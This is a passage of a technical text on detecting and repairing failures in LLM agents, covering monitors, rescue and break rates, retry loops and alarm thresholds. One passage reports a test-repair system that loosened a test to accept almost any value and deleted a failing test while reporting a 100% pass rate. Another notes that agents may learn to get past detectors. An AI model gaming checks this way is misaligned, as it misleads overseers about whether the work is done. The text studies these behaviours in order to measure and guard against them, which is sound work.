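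A logistic combination multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, so several weak warnings can together trigger an alarm that none would trigger alone. Dubey combined the two monitors this way and got a mean AUROC of 0.826 across datasets, compared with 0.802 and 0.807 for the monitors separately. But on seven of the eight datasets the combination did not beat the stronger monitor for that dataset, and it caught fewer failures on all eight. The combination is a reasonable default for an operator who doesn't yet know which monitor suits the agent.

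Some signals are missing on many runs. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, built a detector at Tencent that allows for this. It uses three signals, each scored from 0 to 1: disagreement between repeated runs, user feedback, and an anomaly score. The anomaly score is 0.5 times the share of tool results with errors, plus 0.3 times the share of repeated calls, plus 0.2 if the final reply is empty. The detector's output is

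$$p = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_i w_i m_i u_i s_i + \sum_i v_i(1 - m_i)\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $s_i$ is the signal, $u_i$ is its fixed reliability and $m_i$ is 1 if the signal is available and 0 if not. An available signal contributes its value times its reliability and a learned weight $w_i$. A missing one contributes a learned constant $v_i$.

The constant matters because a feedback score of 0 in this system means that the user explicitly reported success, so filling in 0 for a customer who hasn't replied would count the missing reply as a success report. When Yuan and colleagues filled in zeros on 114 customer-service runs, the AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.45. Filling in the average value worked exactly as well as the learned constant, since both add a fixed amount whenever a signal is missing.

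Even the better AUROC, 0.56, is within the range of chance, because a score with no information would have a standard error of about 0.06 with 83 failures and 31 successes. On the 50 development runs, 25 failures and 25 successes, the AUROC was 0.74. Yuan and colleagues used those runs to set the alarm threshold at 0.7449, which is more precise than 50 runs can support.

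## Repair actions and how often they work

The benefit of an alarm depends on the rescue chance, ρ, the probability that repair turns a flagged failing run into a success. (The break chance, β, is the probability that repair causes a flagged run to fail when it would have succeeded.) The refund agent's detector catches 160 of 200 failing runs. Repair would save 26 of them at a rescue chance of 16% and 72 at 45%. Dubey measured both rescue chances on the same failed runs, changing only what the agent was told before it tried again.

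### From a fresh sample to a handoff

Repair actions differ in how much of the run they replace and how much information they give the agent. The table lists them roughly from the smallest change to the largest, with illustrative examples.

| Action | In the refund example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sample again | The agent drafts one message or tool call afresh | An output that has not yet taken effect |
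| Roll back and retry | The agent continues from an earlier step | A checkpoint, and only reversible actions after it |
| Add a warning | The same, with an instruction to check the work | As for a rollback |
| Name the failed check | "The total does not match the tool results" | A detector that knows which rule failed |
| Supply the corrected value | "The total should be $85" | A check that can compute the right value |
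| Restart the run | The agent begins again from the customer's request | Only reversible actions in the whole run |
| Escalate | A clerk takes over | A person with time, and a readable record |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run at a given step. Saving the conversation is easy because the system only has to store the messages so far. Files and databases take more work because the system needs either a snapshot or a way to reverse every change the agent has made.

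Neither of these can undo anything outside the operator's own systems. Restoring an old copy of the conversation doesn't take back money the customer's bank has received or an email the customer has read. The agent can ask for the money back or send a second email, but these new actions can also fail. The restored conversation also no longer mentions the payment, so the agent may make it again.

One protection is to give each payment a fixed identity. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a design that records the intended action and its identity before sending the action. If the program crashes before recording the result, its replacement sends the action again under the same identity. The receiving system must then return the earlier result, end up in the same state, or force somebody to reconcile the two records. This would stop the refund agent from paying $55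 twice, but it would not change a $55 payment to $85.

### How much of a repair is luck

Some failed runs succeed on a second attempt without any help, because the model samples its words at random. If an operator adds a warning, reruns 100 failures and sees 40 succeed, the warning might have caused all 40 successes or none of them. To measure its effect, the operator needs a control group of failures that are rerun without the warning.

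Dubey's repair trial has such a control. It used 55 runs that the exact checks had flagged and that were actually wrong. Dubey continued each run from the same checkpoint with each of six repair actions, repeated every action three times, and averaged the results. A separate grader, which was not included in the repair prompts, checked whether each new result was right.

| Action after the rollback | Rescue chance | p-value against resampling | Model calls per rescued run |
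|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample only (control) | 16% | | 14.7 |
| General instruction to re-check | 36% | 0.0347 | 5.8 |
| Name the failed check, without values | 45% | 0.0005 | 6.4 |
| Give the finding, with values | 36% | 0.0192 | 8.1 |
| Tell the agent to use its calculator | 28% | 0.17 | 7.2 |
| "Adaptive" policy | 21% | 0.61 | 10.6 |

A p-value here is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the action were no better than resampling. With five comparisons, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck can be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the 0.05 limit by five, which gives 0.01. Naming the failed check is the only action that meets that limit. The general instruction and the finding with values look promising, but the trial doesn't establish that either is better than resampling.

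The results also don't establish that naming the check works better than a general instruction. The gap between 45% and 36% is about five runs out of 55, and the p-values compare each action only with resampling. The general instruction also needed slightly fewer model calls per rescue, and it works with detectors that can't identify what went wrong.

Supplying values helped surprisingly little. In 26 of the 55 cases the hint contained the correct total, yet only about 20 runs per repeat recovered on average. Even if all of those recoveries came from the 26, about six agents per repeat were given the correct total and still failed. Dubey concludes that the benefit of naming the check does not come from giving away the answer, though its actual source is less clear. The calculator result is also odd, since most of the errors were arithmetic and the agent already had the calculator.

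Over all 120 runs in the set, naming the failed check would raise the success rate from 52% to 73%, with 25 failures rescued and no successful run broken. This doesn't show how likely repair is to break a successful run, because the checks flagged none of the successful runs and so none were repaired. The counts also match the low-temperature runs that Dubey had inspected when writing the checks (63 successes, and 57 failures of which the checks flagged 55), so the conditions probably favour a repair based on those checks. A low temperature may also have reduced the control's success rate, because fresh samples then tend to resemble the old ones.

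An agent that is told which check it failed may satisfy the check without fixing the work. The case study *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes this in a system that wrote and repaired tests for a large company's web application. Seven of ten groups of tests eventually passed, after an average of 4.4 rounds of repair. But in one round the system replaced a test that a value equals 5 with one that accepts almost any value. In another group it deleted the test that kept failing, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate. A refund agent could likewise pass a check on its stated total by omitting the total. An operator who counts a repair as successful because the alarm has stopped will therefore overestimate the rescue chance, and needs a separate measure of the outcome, as Dubey had.

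### When trying again cannot help

A retry helps only if the second attempt can produce a different result. In a smaller live test, Dubey planted five kinds of fault in 25 runs and let the system attempt repair after every alarm from the monitor. Retries fixed only one kind, drifting from the goal, and did so in four of five runs. When the tool itself was broken, a retry returned the same broken result.

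The alarm helped those runs by stopping them early. All five runs caught in a loop ended after 10 steps instead of the previous 30. Dubey's system also escalates any tool result with an impossible shape instead of trying to repair it. The same distinction applies to the refund agent's incomplete order record. A second lookup fixes the problem if the order system dropped an item because of a temporary fault, but not if the stored record is itself incomplete.

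### Restarting afterwards or stepping in midway

Li and colleagues compared two existing repair methods for long research tasks, both based on the agent's stated confidence. With AUQ, whenever confidence falls below 80% during the run, the agent pauses to reflect and plan again, repeating this until confidence recovers or the run reaches its step limit. With BrowseConf-Neg, if confidence in the final answer is below 90%, the agent restarts the whole task with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total.

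The comparison of the two methods covered two models on three benchmarks: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-zh and Humanity's Last Exam. Step counts included reflections and abandoned attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and its accuracy kept rising with each additional attempt.

This is consistent with half-way confidence being a weak predictor. Many of the pauses were probably unnecessary, and the agents were already changing direction without prompting. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also differ in their thresholds, in what the agent is told, and in whether it keeps its old conversation. The baseline was a single uninterrupted run, so the gain from using the confidence score can't be separated from the gain from having more attempts.

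Restarting is expensive as well. A BrowseComp run took 32 steps on average, so ten attempts can take more than 300.

### Finding the cause and keeping the correction in force

If an error occurs several steps before its symptom, a retry works better when the agent knows which step went wrong. AgentTether, a repair system by Zhao and colleagues, tries to find that step in a failed run. It splits the run into units, each with an observation, the agent's reasoning, an action and the response, and links units that share something, such as a record or an error message. Two anomaly detectors then mark suspicious units. One was trained on 21,143 successful runs, mostly coding and command-line work, and the other looks for units that are unusual compared with the rest of the run.

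A second model reads the suspicious parts and writes a diagnosis. The system turns this into short guidance that names the type of mistake without giving exact values. For example, it might tell the agent to use an account eligible for savings. The agent reads the guidance at the start of its next attempt. The system also keeps a record across attempts of which problems the agent has already fixed, so that later attempts don't bring them back.

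The researchers tested this on customer-service tasks from τ-bench that Qwen3.7-max had failed, allowing up to three repair attempts per task. The figures are the numbers of tasks repaired:

| Repair | Retail, of 26 | Airline, of 14 | Banking, of 83 | All, of 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 23 | 8 | 22 | 53 (43%) |
| Retry with the grader's assessment of the outcome | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 (39%) |
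| Retry after the agent's own reflection | 23 | 10 | 22 | 55 (45%) |
| AgentTether, guidance only | 24 | 11 | 39 | 74 (60%) |
| AgentTether, guidance and reminders | 25 | 11 | 49 | 85 (69%) |

The retail column shows why a control matters. AgentTether repaired 96% of failures, but retrying without feedback repaired 88%. The gain was much larger on the banking tasks, which are longer and have stricter rules, at 59% against 27%. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the banking figures were 65% and 17%. Feedback that assessed only the outcome did slightly worse than no feedback, perhaps because it directs the agent to the symptom.

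The last two rows differ because agents stop following guidance as a run goes on. Across 173 guided attempts, 71% of agents had broken none of their instructions by the fifth tool call, and fewer than half by the thirteenth. On banking tasks, the share fell below half by the eighth. AgentTether therefore monitors the new attempt and adds a reminder when the agent repeats a call, drifts from the task or skips a required correction. On banking, adding reminders repaired 13 tasks that guidance alone did not, but failed to repair 3 that guidance alone did. The system intervened an average of 29 times per task in those 3, compared with 11 in the other 13.

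AgentTether may not owe its success to finding the exact step where the agent went wrong. The unit it ranked most suspicious was a median of 5.5 units from the agent's first wrong action, hardly better than the 6.0 for a simple rule that favours recent steps. The wider region it marked contained that action in 56 of 78 cases. Removing the detector trained on successful runs cut the repair rate on banking tasks to 28%, about the same as a plain retry, so the detector matters even though its first choice is imprecise.

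These percentages aren't comparable with Dubey's 45%, because Zhao and colleagues repaired only runs that the benchmark's grader had already marked as failures, and they stopped as soon as an attempt passed. The 43% for plain retries is therefore the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds given a perfect grader, which a live refund agent doesn't have. With one guided attempt, AgentTether repaired 43% of the banking failures with Qwen3.7-max and 55% with GPT-5.4.

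### Guidance only when something is wrong

AgentTether acts after a run has failed, whereas the system in *Sentry* makes repairs during the run. At each step, the system checks the current action and the last five steps. If the action is malformed, the system gives the agent the required format and has it rewrite the action. If the agent is stuck or its reasoning doesn't fit what it has observed, the system diagnoses the problem, looks up to five lessons from similar earlier repairs, and adds them to the conversation. It then monitors the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent recovers.

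With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, this raised the average score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 0.17 to 0.47, and the share of real software issues solved on SWE-bench Lite from 20% to 30%. It used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

A better test of the repair itself used 200 points at which the system called for guidance. The researchers copied the run at each point and continued one copy with the guidance and one without. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of the guided copies and 33.5% of the unguided ones. The guided copy had the better final score in 74 pairs and the worse one in 25, and the other 101 pairs tied. The gap between 74 and 25 is far too large to be chance, but in half of the pairs the guidance made no difference to the final score, either because the agent would have succeeded without it or because it failed even with it.

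The timing of the advice also matters. The agent's WebShop score fell from 0.36 to 0.30 when it had the whole collection of lessons in its context throughout, as well as receiving lessons after alarms. Without the test for whether intervention was needed, the score fell to 0.14, below that of the agent with no help.

### Revising or escalating a single message

The smallest repairs replace one message before it takes effect, so nothing has to be undone. Huang and Mueller (2025), in *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, tested this on τ²-bench for Cleanlab, which sells the scoring tool they used, so the results come from the vendor. The tool scores every message and tool call before the system sends or runs it. If the score is below a threshold, the agent is shown its first version with an explanation of the low score, and rewrites it. The new version replaces the old one only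 if it scores higher.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item for a wool overcoat or a peacoat, and the agent is about to look up a fleece jacket. After the revision, the agent tells the customer that no coats are available and mentions the fleece jackets instead.

They also tested escalation, which hands the conversation to a person as soon as one message scores below the threshold. They claim that these strategies cut failure rates by up to 50%. For revision, a comparison with the unmodified agent can't show how much of the improvement a second draft would have brought without the explanation.

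For escalation, the failure rate covers only the conversations that stayed with the agent, so it means little without the share that stayed. In the illustrative refund example, escalating all 240 flagged runs leaves 40 failures among the other 760, which lowers the failure rate from 20% to about 5%. The agent has solved no additional requests, and clerks have 240 more to handle, including 80 that the agent would have got right. Huang and Mueller also write that lower thresholds reduced failures more. This is probably a slip, because the rule escalates scores below the threshold, so a higher threshold should catch more failures.

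### Correcting without outside evidence

All these repairs give the agent new information, whether a failed check, a diagnosis or a warning from a separate scorer. A simpler repair would be to ask the model to review its own answer without new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models of that time struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes became less accurate.

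Newer models give a more mixed picture. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had models answer, review and revise, with no tools or feedback. One set of problems, called SAT, asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, which are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The accuracies before and after revision were:

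| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2.5 Pro in the last column) | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

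The study covers 35 combinations of model and task, including multiple-choice BBEH tasks and three word games. Revision produced a statistically significant gain in 19 combinations and lowered the score in 4. The gains were largest on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, although the verifiability ratings for the BBEH tasks came from other language models.

On SAT, the models seem to be checking their work, since at most 2.1% of answers went from right to wrong. The results on Humanity's Last Exam need more caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 11% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, so it gave up most of the answers it had got right at first. That looks more like guessing again than correcting, and guessing again can raise the score when nearly nine in ten first answers are wrong. The study has no control in which the model simply answers a second time.

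The evidence from agents is less encouraging. In the AgentTether experiment, agents that reflected on their own failed runs repaired 55 of 123, and agents that retried without feedback repaired 53. These agents knew they had failed, an advantage that an agent reviewing its work in live use does not have. Knowing where the mistake is seems to help more. *AhaPro* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues in which models corrected their reasoning better when told where the error was.

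Rechecking the refund agent's answer may catch an error in adding up the items, because the evidence is already in the conversation, but it won't reveal that an item is missing from the order record.

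## When repair breaks runs that would have succeeded

The refund agent's detector flags 160 of the 200 failing runs, but it also flags 80 of the 800 that would succeed, and the system repairs all 240. Suppose that repair has a rescue chance ρ of 0.4 and a break chance β of 0.1. It then rescues 64 runs and breaks 8, a net gain of 56. With a rescue chance of 0.12 and a break chance of 0.56, the same alarms rescue about 19 runs and break about 45, so the agent would do better with no repair at all. (All these figures are illustrative.)

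Over $N$ runs, the change in the number of successes is

$$N\,[\,pD\rho - (1-p)F\beta\,],$$

where $p$ is the base failure rate, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. This is positive when the odds that an alarm is right exceed β/ρ. With the better repair, more than 20% of alarms have to be right; with the worse one, more than 82%. For the refund agent the share is 67%.

At a base failure rate of 2%, the same detector catches 16 failing runs and raises 98 false alarms. Even the better repair rescues about 6 runs and breaks about 10, so operators need to redo this calculation when their agent improves.

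### One critic, three agents

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured the net effect of repair on real agents. Their detector, which they call a critic, is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model trained on 7,636 steps from past runs, with each step labelled by its run's final result. When the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeds 0.6, the system either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, or keeps the action and adds a warning. They tested both repairs with and without probability calibration, and allowed at most three interventions per run.

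The benchmarks were HotPotQA (100 questions that combine facts from several documents), GAIA (30 assistant tasks that involve tools and web pages) and ALFWorld (202 simulated household chores). The table gives success rates averaged over repeated runs:

| Benchmark | Agent | Without critic | With critic, range over four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
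| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks, yet using it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score on HotPotQA by about 26 points. Nothing improved on HotPotQA or GAIA. The largest gain on ALFWorld was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B, with a p-value of 0.014. This evidence is weak because the test is one-sided and the p-value appears to be uncorrected. Correcting for the four variants would raise it to about 0.056.

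### A high AUROC with constant false alarms

The AUROC doesn't tell us how often the critic raised an alarm at a threshold of 0.6. For MiniMax-M2.1, the calibrated critic intervened an average of 2.71 times per task. With a limit of three interventions, at least nine tasks in ten must have had one, and so must most of the runs that would have succeeded. (Another table in the paper gives an average of 3.1, which is above the limit, so the counts may not be exact.)

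In use, the critic also did little better than chance. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 51% of tasks with the critic and on 49% with random interventions at the same rate. Vasudev and colleagues take this to mean that the harm comes from intervening at all, not from poor timing. But a critic that couldn't separate good runs from bad ones when it mattered would be expected to produce the same result. The 0.94 comes from 1,372 samples drawn from only 21 tasks, and it may well be lower for the opening steps, when the critic has little evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a detector with few false alarms would do harm.

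### How the damage happened

In every run that the critic appeared to break, the agent had succeeded by its first or second step when run without the critic. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without the critic, Qwen-3-8B immediately and correctly answered "gweilo". With the critic, three alarms led it to drop that answer and return Chinese characters instead. In another run, the agent had the right answer at once, but an alarm led it to search, the search triggered another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Running out of steps without answering was the main problem for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, where the share of runs with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

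The paper recommends never intervening in the first two steps, which it estimates would recover 2 to 3 points. This may not suit every task. On ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B's success rate was 6.9% with calibrated rollbacks allowed at any step and 4.3% with them allowed only late in the run, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

Repair can also break a run by repeating an action that had already worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested agents on tools that sometimes returned an unclear error. An agent that retried without checking duplicated a customer activation in 20% of runs with mild faults and 72% of runs with severe ones. Checking first whether the activation had gone through cut these figures to 0% and 20%.

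### The ceiling for a perfect detector

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the gain from a perfect critic by counting interventions only on runs that had failed without one. On HotPotQA, the three agents would have gained 7.7, 4.7 and 4.0 points. In the formula above, a perfect detector has $D = 1$ and $F = 0$, so the gain is $p\rho$. These ceilings therefore apply only to the repair tested, a rollback with at most a generic warning. A repair with a higher rescue chance would have a higher ceiling.

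Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, assuming a judge that always picks the right run. The paper recommends this kind of selection when repair breaks more runs than it rescues. When the critic chose between a successful and a failed run, it was right in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B.

### Broken runs and ordinary variation

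The study counts a run as broken if the agent succeeded without the critic and failed with it. But some tasks will go from success to failure by chance, and the paper has no control that compares two runs without the critic.

Running each task twice gives a rough estimate of how often outcomes change without any repair. For Qwen-3-8B, keeping the better of two ordinary runs raised success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%, so in 11% of tasks the second run succeeded where the first had failed. The reverse should happen about as often, so variation alone should produce about 11 apparent rescues and 11 apparent breaks in 100 tasks. In the 100 tasks for which the paper lists both counts, there were 7 rescues and 11 breaks. Reusing the same random seed may have removed some of this variation, but the 11 broken runs alone are not evidence that repair did harm.

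Random changes in the two directions cancel out on average, so the success rates in the table are still a fair comparison, and a drop of 26 points is far too large to be noise. The separate counts of rescues and breaks are much less reliable. For HotPotQA and GAIA combined, the paper reports 66 rescues and 31 breaks for Qwen-3-8B, and 58 rescues and 13 breaks for GLM-4.7. Those counts would mean clear gains, but in the paper's main results neither agent gained in any variant on either benchmark.

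### Rates over all runs and rates per alarm

Vasudev and colleagues define $r$ as the share of all failing runs that succeed once the critic is in place, and $d$ as the share of all successful runs that then fail. Success rises by $pr - (1-p)d$, so the critic helps when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

This is the same calculation as for the refund agent, except that the rates $r$ and $d$ include the detector's effect. If runs without an alarm have the same outcome as before, then $r = D\rho$ and $d = F\beta$. For the refund detector with the better repair, $r$ is 0.32 and $d$ is 0.01, so repair fixes more runs than it breaks when the base failure rate is above 3%.

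The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse. The example of the worse refund repair uses 0.12 and 0.56 as ρ and β, but these numbers are the values of $r$ and $d$ from the paper's ALFWorld pilot. If they were used as $r$ and $d$ here, they would apply to all 1,000 refund runs instead of only the 240 with alarms, and the repair would rescue 24 runs and break 448.

The paper says that moving the threshold leaves the ratio of $d$ to $r$ unchanged. That can't be right in general, because the ratio is $F\beta/D\rho$ and $F/D$ varies along the ROC curve. The three illustrative refund thresholds give very different net effects, assuming that ρ and β stay the same (in practice they may shift a little as the mix of flagged runs changes):

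| Threshold | Failing runs caught | False alarms | Net effect, ρ = 0.4, β = 0.1 | Net effect, ρ = 0.12, β = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 | 16 | +38 | +3 |
| 0.60 | 160 | 80 | +56 | −26 |
| 0.35 | 186 | 240 | +50 | −112 |

At the highest threshold even the worse repair does slightly more good than harm.

The paper includes a threshold sweep for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA. At thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, the agent succeeded on 51%, 43%, 51%, 54%, 52% and 48% of tasks, compared with 57% without the critic. The paper calls 0.7 the best threshold, but with 100 tasks each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of the differences between thresholds are within noise. At 0.6, the main experiment gave 54.7%, averaged over three repeats, while the sweep gave 51%. All six thresholds scored below 57%, which is reasonable evidence that the critic did harm over this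 range. The sweep doesn't establish which threshold is best, or whether some threshold would help with a better detector.

### Testing a repair on a small pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without a repair before deploying it, to estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$. They suggest deploying it only if $p$ exceeds $d/(r+d)$ by a safety margin.

Their ALFWorld pilot used 50 tasks with Qwen-3-8B, which failed about 89% of the time. The estimated $r$ of 12% and $d$ of 56% put the break-even failure rate at 82%, so the pilot predicted a gain. The percentages fit 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded without the critic. With the critic, nine of those 16 failed and 16 of the other 134 were rescued. If rescues and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would happen about 23% of the time. Later results pointed the same way as the prediction, but the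 pilot was too small to establish a gain.

In the pilot's own data, $p > d/(r+d)$ holds exactly when rescues outnumber breaks. A small pilot can therefore detect a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's but not a loss of two or three points. It also gives very little information about a reliable agent, since 50 refund runs with a 2% failure rate would include about one failure to rescue. To estimate β, the operator could instead take successful runs that raised an alarm, copy each one at the alarm in a test system, and continue it with and without the repair.

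### Retrying until the detector accepts

The repairs so far stop after a few attempts, but an operator might instead let the agent retry until the detector accepts an output. The refund detector accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, each attempt has a 45% chance of being correct and accepted and a 10% chance of being wrong and accepted, so 10 in 55 accepted outputs, or 18%, are wrong. If the agent is right only 10% of the time, those chances are 9% and 18%, and 67% of accepted outputs are wrong.

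More retries don't lower that share, because a rejection only sends the agent back to make the same kind of attempt. Whether the detector accepts the first output or the fifth, the odds that it is right are the same. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending with a right output within $n$ attempts as

$$\frac{a}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^n\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the chance that an attempt is accepted and $a$ is the chance that it is both accepted and right. Retrying brings the second factor closer to 1, but the result can never exceed $a/s$. Without a limit, the loop takes $1/s$ attempts on average, or 1.8 and 3.7 in the two examples. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, include a similar law in a general theory of what agent systems cost to run.

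Real detectors can be worse than the one in the example. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier for a retail agent accepted 76 of 92 correct runs and 54 of 137 incorrect ones, so 42% of the runs it accepted were incorrect. If those rates held on every attempt, that share would stay at 42% even with unlimited retries.

A stricter detector makes a wrong final output less likely but requires more attempts. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares two ways of checking web agents. Checking programs written by a model accepted 3.5% of failed outcomes and 77.8% of valid ones, while a model judging each outcome directly accepted 31.7% and 98.6%. If an agent is right 10% of the time and retries until an output is accepted, it would end with a wrong output 29% of the time with the programs and 74% with the judge. It would need about nine attempts on average with the programs and fewer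 than three with the judge.

### Why later acceptances are worse

The share of wrong outputs stays constant only if every request is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent is right 90% of the time on half of the requests and 10% of the time on the other half. It is still right half the time overall, and the first attempt gives the same results as before. After that, most of the requests still in the loop are hard ones. For 1,000 illustrative requests:

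| Attempts allowed | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Nothing accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| 2 | 552 | 167 | 281 | 23% |
| 3 | 587 | 216 | 197 | 27% |
| 5 | 620 | 276 | 104 | 31% |
| No limit | 655 | 345 | 0 | 35% |

From the third attempt on, each further attempt adds more wrong outputs than right ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They had models generate up to 200 solutions per task, accepted the first that passed a short set of tests, and graded it with a much larger set. The share of wrong acceptances rose with the number of attempts. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. In their theoretical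 model, with harm ten times the benefit, the best choice for almost every model was to make no attempts. The models are now old, but the argument holds whenever the detector accepts some wrong outputs.

They also found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed. Iyengar reports that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong solutions passed the tests, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. These results are compatible because the first is a share of accepted solutions and the second is a share of wrong ones. A strong model's mistakes are harder to detect, but it makes far fewer of them. An operator who upgrades the agent therefore has to measure the detector's error rates again.

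### When the detector repeats its mistakes

For an agent that is right half the time, checking each accepted refund a second time would cut the share of accepted refunds that are wrong from 18% to about 5% if the two checks made independent errors. If the second check always repeats the first one's verdict, the share stays at 18%.

Model judges often accept wrong answers. Iyengar examined eight judges on mathematics problems and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote over nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut wrong acceptances by a quarter, so it is worth testing whether extra checks help before relying on them.

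Correlated errors also make retries worse when the detector is most lenient on the requests the agent finds hardest. In the example with easy and hard requests, suppose the detector passes 5% of wrong outputs on the easy half and 35% on the hard half. The average is still 20%, but with unlimited retries the share of wrong outputs rises from 35% to 39%. Clustering alone doesn't have this effect. If the agent is right half the time on every request, and wrong outputs always pass on a fifth of requests and never on the rest, the final share is 11%, down from the original 18%.

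An agent that sees why the detector rejected its work may also learn to get past the detector. In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) warn that false acceptances can build up this way, and develop stopping rules to control the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. A simpler mistake is to rerun an unreliable check on the same output until it passes, which, as Jarmak points out, favours outputs that passed by luck.

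### Setting an attempt limit

If the agent can never get a request right, capping the number of attempts limits the chance that the detector accepts a wrong answer. Suppose the order record is incomplete, every refund is wrong, and the detector has an independent 20% chance of passing each one. The chance that a wrong refund is accepted is 20% with one attempt, 49% with three and 67% with five. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives the general formula, $1-(1-\alpha)^m$ for a false acceptance rate α and $m$ attempts, and notes that reliability figures for agents usually ignore the number of retries.

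Some repair loops would never end without a limit. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by language models and found that 88% to 96% of wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every output on a given task. Retrying can't get an output past such a program, so the request should go to a person.

Too strict a threshold can also lower the success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through a model judge lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct solutions and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best setting was no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more, so an operator has to choose the threshold and the attempt limit together.

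Even one retry may help less than expected. Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, gave two small models 72 programming tasks and allowed one more attempt whenever simple tests rejected the first. A fresh attempt raised the number solved from 37 to 43 for one model and from 40 to 45 for the other, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction. The tests never rejected a correct solution, so no retry could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. However, they also passed some wrong first answers, which never got a retry, so even a perfect second attempt would have left 17 tasks unsolved for the first model and 9 for the second.

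The limit can vary by request. If an agent has a chance $q$ of success on each attempt, the chance that it fails $k$ times and then succeeds is $q(1-q)^k$, which is highest when $q = 1/(k+1)$. A fourth attempt therefore helps most on requests with a success chance of about 25%, and very little on those that are nearly certain or nearly hopeless. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, used a related model's past results to decide which problems should get more attempts. This raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27% with the same total budget, but the gain almost disappeared when the detector accepted 5% of wrong answers. If an agent is right on only 2% of attempts, about 71% of the answers a detector accepts will be wrong, even if it accepts every right answer and just 5% of wrong ones.

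## Choosing the threshold from costs and benefits

A repair is worth making only if the run is likely enough to fail. An operator can calculate the minimum probability of failure from estimates of the rescue chance ρ, the break chance β and the cost of the repair. Most scores are not probabilities, so the operator has to convert them before comparing them with this threshold.

### Turning a score into a probability of failure

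The conversion relies on past runs with known results. Suppose the refund agent's operator sorts 1,000 labelled runs by score and gets these illustrative results:

| Score | Runs | Average score | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | 116 | 0.90 | 100 | 86% |
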